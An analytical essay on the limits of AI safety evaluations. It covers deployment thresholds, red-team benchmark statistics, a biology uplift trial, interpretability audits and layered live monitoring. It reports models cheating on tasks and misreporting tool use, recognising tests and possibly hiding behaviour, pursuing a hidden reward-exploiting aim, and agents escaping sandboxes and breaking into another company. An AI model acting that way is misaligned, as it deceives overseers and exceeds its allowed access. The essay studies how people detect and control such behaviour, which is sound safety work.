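The developer's loss satisfies the condition. The losses from releasing a system and from withholding it are each a straight line, the developer always chooses whichever is lower, and the lower of two straight lines is concave. As Iqbal and Rainforth note, it isn't irrational for someone in the neighbour's position to prefer less informative data, since their beliefs and values are unchanged but someone else is making the decision.

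Most people are somewhere between the developer and the neighbour. Suppose someone values each release as the developer does but thinks a catastrophe is 500 times as bad as a release is good, so their own line would be 0.2 per cent. A perfect test leaves them better off, because each released system then carries only a 0.1 per cent risk, but a test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous systems leaves them much worse off than no test. They start to gain only when the test catches about 98 per cent.

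A developer can also lose from better data if somebody else sets its line. Suppose a regulator imposes the 2 per cent line on a developer that would privately accept 15 per cent. If one system in ten is dangerous, the developer can release everything as long as nobody examines the systems closely, whereas a perfect test would block a tenth of its releases.

This gives people inside a company reasons to favour particular tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) helps to explain those reasons. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

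With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that reveals the truth leads to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge, who knows how the investigation works, then convicts 60 per cent of defendants. A result pointing to guilt leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

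In the deployment version of this example, a product team that wants as many releases as possible takes the prosecutor's place, and a 2 per cent line takes the judge's. If three systems in ten are dangerous, the team releases 70 per cent of systems with a perfect test and 87 per cent with the barely sufficient test, which is the most that any honestly reported test allows. The barely sufficient test also exposes the neighbour to the highest possible risk.

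Here, the person choosing the test gains nothing from testing if the other party would already do what they want by default. So when only one system in ten is dangerous, the product team should oppose any testing. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model provides no evidence that AI developers choose tests this way, but it shows that requiring honest results isn't enough to prevent it.

### The safety margin

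Many rules include a safety margin between the best estimate of risk and the line, and its size usually depends partly on how uncertain the estimate is. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after including such a margin. The margin must account for the limits of risk assessments, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The chapter doesn't set the margin's size, so a developer whose past assessments proved accurate could presumably argue for a smaller one. The same argument comes up over reactors and fisheries.

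Suppose a developer releases a system only if it is 95 per cent sure that the true risk is below 2 per cent. With small risks, it is natural to think of errors as factors, so that an estimate might be three times too high or three times too low. Assume a *lognormal* error, which means that the logarithm of the true risk follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the central estimate. Let σ be the standard error in powers of ten. The highest central estimate that the rule permits is then

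2% × 10^(−1.645σ)

and the expected risk of a system at that limit is the central estimate multiplied by exp((2.303σ)²/2).

| Standard error (σ) | As a factor | Highest central estimate permitted | Expected risk at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.30% | 0.58% |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.78% | 0.92% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.37% | 1.41% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |

The expected risk is higher than the central estimate because a tenfold underestimate adds more danger than a tenfold overestimate removes. Halving the standard error from 0.5 to 0.25 more than doubles the permitted central estimate, so a developer that deploys as much capability as the rule allows takes an expected risk of 0.92 per cent instead of 0.58 per cent. With perfect measurement, the expected risk rises to 2 per cent.

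A measurement guide from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2012) distinguishes the *consumer's risk* of accepting an item that fails the standard from the *producer's risk* of rejecting one that meets it. The 95 per cent rule holds the consumer's risk at 5 per cent for a system at the limit, however accurate the measurement is. Greater accuracy therefore benefits only the producer, who is allowed to release more.

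A more accurate estimate does benefit the public by making the worst surprises less severe, even as the expected harm goes up. At a standard error of 0.5, one system in a hundred at the limit has a true risk above 4.4 per cent. At a standard error of 0.25, the risk level exceeded by one system in a hundred falls to 3.0 per cent.

The loosening occurs because the rule compares an upper bound on the risk with the line. If the developer compared the expected risk instead, a system at the limit would have an expected risk of 2 per cent at any level of accuracy. Better measurement would then raise the permitted central estimate from 1.03 to 1.69 per cent without raising the expected harm. But the expected-risk rule allows a much higher risk to begin with, so it is hardly safer.

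Greater accuracy lowers the expected risk when measurement is very poor, but raises it once the standard error falls below about 0.7. At a standard error of 1, the permitted central estimate is only about 0.05 per cent, but the expected risk is about 0.6 per cent. More than half of that risk comes from the small chance that the estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred or more.

Errors of the size in the table are realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply in each, and counted the bad replies. They then checked the forecasts against the new models' behaviour after release.

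The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The average error was a factor of 1.75 when the conversations came from recent use of OpenAI's products, and 2.44 when they came from an older public collection. If the errors were lognormal, the standard error would be about 0.3 for OpenAI's data and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the public data. The improvement from better data would then be close to the one in the example.

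One forecast was much further off. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and later found 35.2. If forecast errors were lognormal with a standard error of 0.3, a 21-fold miss would occur less than once in 10,000 forecasts, but this one occurred among 20 categories of misbehaviour for a single model. A developer that set its margin by its average accuracy would make the margin too thin.

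The method also covers only fairly common behaviour. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of 1 million. So these figures don't give the standard error for catastrophic risk, which could be far larger.

Other uncertainties limit how much a better evaluation can shrink the margin. The European Commission also wants the margin to cover improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment and the possibility that people will get round its safeguards. Suppose these add an independent error of 0.5. If the developer halves its evaluation error from 0.5 to 0.25, the combined error falls only from 0.71 to 0.56. The expected risk at the limit rises from 0.52 to 0.55 per cent, so the better evaluation barely loosens deployment.

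A margin can also change the default decision. When one system in ten is dangerous, a developer that looks only at its best estimate of the risk, 1.09 per cent, releases every system because that estimate is under the line. A developer that wants to be 95 per cent sure of being under the line releases none, because each system has a 10 per cent chance of being over it. A perfect test makes the first developer release fewer systems and the second release more.

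### When noise seems to improve quality

Noisy testing can make the released systems look better on average, even though it makes the decisions worse. In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) study this for any process that accepts whatever scores above a fixed cut-off, such as an admissions test. Each item's score is its true value plus an error, and they examine what happens when every error is multiplied by the same factor.

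Their measure of bad decisions, *selection loss*, weights each wrong acceptance or rejection by how far the item's true value is from the cut-off, so a mistake about a borderline item adds little to the loss. At a fixed cut-off, less noise never increases this loss. If an error is large enough to push an item onto the wrong side of the cut-off, making errors larger can't bring that item back, and it may push other items across.

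The average quality of the items that pass behaves differently. Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves. If more than about 80 per cent of items (79.95, more precisely) would pass without noise, adding noise raises the average quality of those that pass until the pass rate falls to that level. Further noise lowers it. If fewer would pass without noise, any noise lowers the average. When errors tend to favour items that are already good, noise can raise the average at any noise-free pass rate above 50 per cent.

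In the AI case, the true value is how safe a system is, and the cut-off is the pass mark on a safety test. If 950 of every 1,000 systems are safe enough, a test without errors passes exactly those 950. If the test's errors are as large as the typical differences in safety between systems, it passes about 878, by the formulas in Lu and Smits. It wrongly rejects about 90 safe systems and wrongly passes about 18 unsafe ones.

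Even so, the average safety of the systems that pass rises from 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations above the average of all 1,000, so anyone who compared the two tests on that measure would choose the worse one. The increase occurs because many of the wrongly rejected systems were only just acceptable, and removing them raises the average by more than the 18 dangerous systems lower it.

This depends on how you measure safety. Suppose the bell curve describes the logarithm of risk, and a difference of one standard deviation means ten times the risk. The 18 dangerous systems then matter far more, and the same noise raises the average risk of the released systems by more than a third, even though their average on the logarithmic scale improves. The logarithmic scale is probably more realistic for catastrophic harm, where a few very dangerous systems could account for most of the expected damage.

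Lu and Smits also assume that the decision-maker compares the raw score with the cut-off, as with a preset pass mark on an evaluation. The developer in the earlier examples instead estimates how dangerous the system is from its result, how noisy the test is and how dangerous such systems usually are. The difference is clearest when the test is useless. With a fixed pass mark, very large errors fail about half of all systems more or less at random, which halves the risk taken by a developer that would otherwise have released everything. A developer that updates its beliefs ignores a useless test and sticks to its default decision.

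If the developer in the example allows for the noise before comparing a system with the line, it releases about 990 of the 1,000 systems. The released systems' average safety is only 0.02 standard deviations above the overall average. The puzzle disappears with this adjustment because, under the same bell-curve assumptions, less noise always raises the average safety of the systems released.

Reducing noise also helps whenever the number of releases is fixed in advance. Lu and Smits prove that, at a fixed selection rate, it never lowers the share of selected items that meet any given standard. A developer that trains several versions of a model and releases only the one that scores as safest is in roughly this position. A better test can't lead the developer to release more versions, so the developer picks a safer one.

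## What can today's evaluations establish about rare, severe harm?

In the earlier examples of imperfect tests, the developer knew what share of dangerous systems its test would catch. For severe harm nobody knows this share, because nobody has a collection of catastrophic systems to try the test on. Often, a developer's staff have sent the model several hundred dangerous requests and got no harmful answers. How much this result should lower the estimated risk depends on how rare the harm is, and for very rare harms it should lower the estimate very little.

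### What 520 clean answers are worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, though, and readers can check it for themselves. (The central idea comes from a 1983 article about medical trials in which nothing went wrong.)

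Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of dangerous prompts. It gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now compare two possibilities, an unacceptable harm rate *u* and an acceptable one *a*. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability if the rate is *u*, divided by its probability if the rate is *a*:

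R = [(1 − *u*) / (1 − *a*)]ⁿ

A clean result multiplies the odds that the rate is unacceptable by R, the probability of a clean result if the rate is unacceptable divided by the probability if it is acceptable. The odds stay the same if R is 1 and fall by a factor of 100 if R is 0.01.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.001 would give no harmful responses to the full set about 59 per cent of the time, and a model with half that rate about 77 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio R, the first probability divided by the second, is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44 per cent probability after seeing no harmful responses.

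An approximation helps show why. When harm is rare, the logarithm of R is close to −*n*(*u* − *a*), where *n*(*u* − *a*) is the number of extra failures expected from the worse model. Here that number is 520 × 0.0005, or about a quarter of a failure, so it isn't surprising to see none.

Turning the formula round gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach a chosen R:

*n* = ln R / ln[(1 − *u*) / (1 − *a*)]

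| Harm rate to distinguish from half that rate | Clean prompts for a twofold shift | For a tenfold shift | For a hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A decision-maker who starts from even odds that a model is safe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence that raises those odds a hundredfold before releasing it. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is plenty to provide such evidence for harms that occur once in 100 dangerous prompts, but far too few for harms that occur once in 10,000.

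Kaur argues partly against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and the top row supports this. A clean run through AdvBench shifts the odds between a harm rate of 1 per cent and one of 0.5 per cent nearly 14-fold, in favour of the lower rate. But every testing budget has an *evidential ceiling*, the largest factor by which a single result could shift the odds. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't shift the odds between a harm rate and half that rate even twofold if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. We don't know whether help with biological weapons is that rare, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

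All these figures hold only if the prompts are independent trials, and in real benchmarks they aren't. Designers write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse its paraphrases too. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones. So the numbers in the table are too low for any benchmark built this way.

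A harm rate per prompt also differs from the risk that a developer compares with its deployment line, which covers the whole time the system is in use. Suppose people make a million serious attempts to misuse a system, and one success is enough for a catastrophe. The total risk stays below 10 in 10,000 only if the failure rate per attempt is below about one in a billion. If a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to establish a rate that low.

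That is an extreme case, because most harmful answers don't result in any harm. But it shows why an estimate of catastrophic risk has to depend mostly on other factors, such as how many people would try, what else they would need and whether anyone would stop them.

### Tests that discriminate better

Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose an expert spends a week trying to get dangerous help out of a model, and this succeeds against 90 per cent of unacceptable systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, R is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to match that at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. After three failed campaigns by separate experts, R is below 0.002.

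How much evaluators can learn from a test depends on the gap between the two success rates. A campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of unacceptable systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones gives an R of only about 0.67 when it fails, even though the attackers are just as good at breaking dangerous systems. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate, which evaluators usually report, the wrong measure of a test's worth. The campaign also counts as one trial no matter how many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the answer to the last.

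The 90 per cent figure is hard to verify. To check it, evaluators have to run the same campaign on a model that they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability.

If evaluators attack a model and get a dangerous answer they can reproduce, they have strong evidence that the model can give one, however rarely it would in ordinary use. Tests for rare harm can therefore establish danger much more readily than safety. Under a fixed line, a clean result on a small benchmark will mostly leave the default decision unchanged, and it isn't enough for a developer that has to rule a danger out.

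### From a test result to a claim of safety

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true, besides having a large enough sample, before a failed task shows that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In the usual procedure, as they describe it, evaluators think of ways the model could cause harm, design *proxy tasks* that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the evaluators infer that it is safe to deploy.

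For a model that already exists, this inference assumes that the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, if the developers understood the threats as well as the attackers did. They saw no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, because such a model might find routes that no human would think of, or underperform on purpose.

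Developers also use tests on today's models to judge how soon a later one will be dangerous. This requires more assumptions, including that some milder ability always appears before the dangerous one and that the gap between them is long enough for somebody to notice. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers could not justify either assumption. They were more hopeful about tracking what goes into a model, such as computing power and data.

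Proxy tests can support an argument for safety only if the model fails them, and in biology the models now pass. In a post for METR (2026), an organiser of a laboratory trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies used to rely partly on their models doing worse than experts on such tests. Once the models do better, the tests can't rule out the danger, but they don't show that it exists either.

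The time gap also looks doubtful. The same post says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September model, on five tasks with 10 business days of access. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

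It is hard to say which evaluation scores should count as dangerous. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes a team at Anthropic that spent months on this question. The team considered worrying about hacking only if a model had certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering skill together, but couldn't defend any particular combination. Failing a handful of narrow tasks also doesn't show that a model is harmless, since it could still do harm in other ways.

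### A trial with novices

One alternative to proxy questions is to watch people attempt something close to the real task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

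Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. At growing cells, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

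The upper end of that range makes a fivefold boost from those models, for people like these, very unlikely. The headline comparison is much weaker evidence, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial would therefore have found no significant difference 64 per cent of the time if AI had doubled the odds, and at least 95 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. So the lack of a significant difference gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 between a doubling and no effect. The trial took a team of four a year and cost $1.9 million, but it changed the odds of a doubling only slightly more than 520 clean prompts changed the odds in Kaur's example.

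The trial also went out of date quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41 per cent rather than 21.

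Bad advice therefore caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could show a larger effect, but they can't estimate its size from their reanalysis, since people who got the right advice might still have failed at the lab work.

It is also unclear how much even a dramatic result should change an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold boost in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates converged noticeably after they saw the actual result and each other's forecasts. A developer that sets its safety margin by the spread of expert opinion would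 now keep a smaller margin, although closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean the estimates are more accurate.

### Three answers for one model

Tests of what models can do on their own have run into a different problem, which is that models sometimes cheat. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

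| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the time horizon of leading models doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, the gap created by different ways of scoring cheating equals about 16 months of AI progress.

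Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest engineering the model can do. But someone worried about a model working against its developers may see finding an unguarded shortcut as a dangerous skill in itself.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This seems reasonable, but it means the conclusion came mostly from the evaluators' beliefs about models in general. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

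Besides cheating, the intervals are wide because evaluators have been running out of tasks that are too hard for the models. They need some of these tasks to estimate a model's ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

METR updated its tests in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The longer tasks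 extend the range of the measurement, and the open-ended ones begin to cover work that a computer can't mark automatically, but neither turns a time horizon into a probability of severe harm.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested increasingly often over the course of an experimental training run. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment.

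A model could note that a scenario looks artificial and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so recognising a test doesn't mean the model is hiding something from it. Its written reasoning is also incomplete evidence of what it recognises, which is one reason researchers look for signs of awareness inside the model.

Still, even a modest chance of concealment puts a hard limit on what a clean result can show. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well throughout. A dangerous model then produces a clean result at least 30 per cent of the time, and an acceptable model does so at most 100 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below 0.3, however many prompts the test has. Someone who starts from even odds would still think there is at least a 23 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. To get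 the hundredfold shift in the earlier table, a developer would first have to be at least 99 per cent sure that a dangerous model would not recognise the test and behave well throughout.

In the earlier example of a test that catches only some dangerous systems, the same 30 per cent means the test catches at most 70 per cent of them. More tests of the same kind don't help if the model recognises all of them. Kaur adds that the comparison with a known dangerous model also fails. If that model doesn't recognise the test and the new one does, evaluators will overestimate how much their test catches.

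Evaluation awareness makes bad behaviour hard to interpret too. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary testing before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

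### Which way the errors push

These faults don't all make a system look safer than it is. Some make it look more dangerous.

| Source of error | Effect on estimated risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine |
| The model recognises the test and holds back | Too low | A dangerous model passes a test of any length |
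| Evaluators treat related prompts as independent | Too low | 520 prompts carry the evidence of about 153 |
| Better models and tools arrive later | Too low | Models from 2026 avoid mistakes that misled novices in 2025 |
| Evaluators switch safeguards off | Too high | The trial's models ran without safety classifiers |
| The proxy is easier than the real task | Too high | Participants got a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials |
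| Cheating counts as success | Too high | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon jumps past 270 hours |

Virology test scores can both overstate and understate what novices could do with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22 per cent on one well-known test, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own scored 55 to 61 per cent. Novices with AI outscored the experts, but similar people got no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory, so the written test probably overstates what a novice could do. But the models scored about twice as high alone as novices did using them, so people who learned to use them properly might get much further.

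For this reason, we don't know whether even the most careful studies overstate or understate the risk overall. The organiser writing for METR says that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

Testing a model without safeguards overstates the risk when people can reach the model only through a working filter. But it is the relevant test if someone steals the model or finds a way around the filter.

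Errors that overstate risk are also easier to notice than errors that understate it. Evaluators know when they have switched off a classifier or supplied a laboratory, so they can argue for a lower estimate. They generally don't know which prompt would have drawn out a hidden ability, or whether the model detected the test. A developer that corrects only for the errors it knows about will therefore tend to lower its estimate, even when the unknown errors are larger.

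## Which techniques measure risk, which reduce it, and which do both?

One way to sort safety techniques is to ask whether the deployed system would be any safer if the developer ignored the technique's results. If so, the technique is at least partly mitigation. Otherwise it is measurement, however useful. A test is measurement because running it doesn't change the system.

Here, "result" means what the staff learn. A misuse filter classifies every request, and it makes a product safer only if the product acts on those classifications. But the filter keeps blocking requests even if nobody at the company reads its logs, whereas an evaluation report that nobody reads has no effect.

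| Technique | Safer if staff ignored what they learned? | Main role | How it can take on the other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | No | Measurement | Staff train the model to refuse the dangerous tasks |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the system) | No | Measurement | Successful attacks become training examples |
| Interpretability audit | No | Measurement | Staff trace a fault to its cause and retrain |
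| Steering of internal representations | Yes, if it stays on after release | Mitigation | During a test, it shows how the model behaves in a different internal state |
| Safety training | Yes, if it works | Mitigation | Faults that keep coming back suggest a poor training method |
| Misuse filter | Yes | Mitigation | Its logs show what people try to do |
| Live monitoring | Only if an alert stops something | Both | Alerts stop harmful actions, and records of them improve the estimate |

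Red-teaming measures risk, but it is easy to mistake for a technique that reduces risk because developers usually report it together with the repairs that follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a programme of "jailbreak testing and remediation", where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. The testing finds the weaknesses, but only the remediation makes Astra harder to jailbreak.

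Measurement can lower risk by showing a developer what to repair, as well as by persuading it to withhold a system. When OpenAI's staff tried out a model built for long-running tasks, they saw failures that the company's evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company used these failures to build new evaluations, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring, and then restored limited access.

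### Reading a model's internals

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms that list layer by layer before it produces the next word. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. If **h** is the list of activations, the simplest probe computes

score = **w** · **h** + b

Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant b so that the score is high for examples with some property, such as statements that are false according to information available to the model, and low for other examples. They can then run the probe on new text. However, a probe detects only properties its makers had labelled examples of, and it may respond to something else that accompanied the property in those examples.

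*Dictionary learning* doesn't require anyone to choose the property in advance. It approximates the activations as a sum of fixed directions **d**, each with its own strength f:

**h** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

There may be millions of directions, but only a few have a strength above zero for any given text. To find them, researchers minimise the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength:

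‖**h** − Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

They then look at the texts in which a direction, called a *feature*, is strongly active and guess what it represents. This suits an audit because the fault may be something nobody thought to look for. But the label is a guess, so a feature labelled "deception" might be as active in a story about a con man as in a lie to the user.

An audit of internals usually combines these tools with ordinary questioning. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train such models. They gave the model to four teams that did not know about the aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

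Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. Because every team examined the same flawed model, the trial couldn't measure the rate of false alarms. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman finds the trial encouraging but acknowledges that its circumstances were relatively favourable.

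If audits catch three quarters of models with hidden aims and clear every model without them, a clean audit would lower a 30 per cent suspicion of hidden aims to about 10 per cent. That is useful, but it leaves far too much doubt to support a claim about risks of 10 in 10,000.

In its 2025 pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found internal representations connected with recognising a test and suppressed them during some of the tests. According to the model's system card, some misbehaviour then became more common, so the ordinary tests had probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Suppressing the representations was a form of steering, but here it measured risk rather than reducing it, because Anthropic did it only during testing and left the released model unchanged.

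Outside assessors are starting to do similar work. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is Goodfire, an interpretability company that will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its main tasks include monitoring and debugging training runs, so its findings could lead directly to fixes.

### When the same tools reduce risk

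Once researchers have a direction **v** that corresponds to some behaviour, they can add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

new **h** = **h** + α**v**

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Steering counts as mitigation if the developer leaves this change on after release or builds it into the model permanently. One well-studied direction affects whether a model refuses a request. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that AI agents working to make models resist jailbreaks combined safety training with edits to this direction.

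Probes can also reduce risk, because they take so little compute that they can run all the time. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes on a model's activations are the first layer of OpenAI's live monitoring. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record to decide whether a person should step in.

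The later layers matter because harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million actions, it flags 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged actions are harmful.

This counts as mitigation because of the response to an alert. If OpenAI's teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the flagged process halts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The process would therefore stop even if everyone ignored the alert.

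OpenAI tried the system on its records of a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after that incident. An escape in September is a better test. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring gave staff a chance to intervene during the training run, though it did not prevent the escape.

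### Training until the test passes

In his essay, Bowman proposes that developers train a model and audit it in several largely independent ways. If they find a warning sign, they would look for its cause, rewind the training, change it and try again until a model shows no warning signs. Anthropic did something similar with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions and found *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task intended. It then partially fixed the problem by changing the training.

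In this loop, the audits measure risk and the retraining reduces it. But Bowman acknowledges that each repetition applies some selection pressure against the audits. If a model passes only after many attempts, the developer may have selected one that evades the audits but is still dangerous.

Part of this problem arises even if retraining does not hide faults. Suppose the staff think their training method is equally likely to be good or poor. A good method produces a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, and a poor one does so 90 per cent of the time. Their audit catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and passes every safe one. They discard any model that fails and train another from scratch.

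| Models that failed before one passed | Chance that the passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 62% |
| Many | 64% |

The audit works just as well on the third model as on the first. But each model that fails is evidence that the training method is poor, so when a model finally passes, it is more likely that the audit has missed something.

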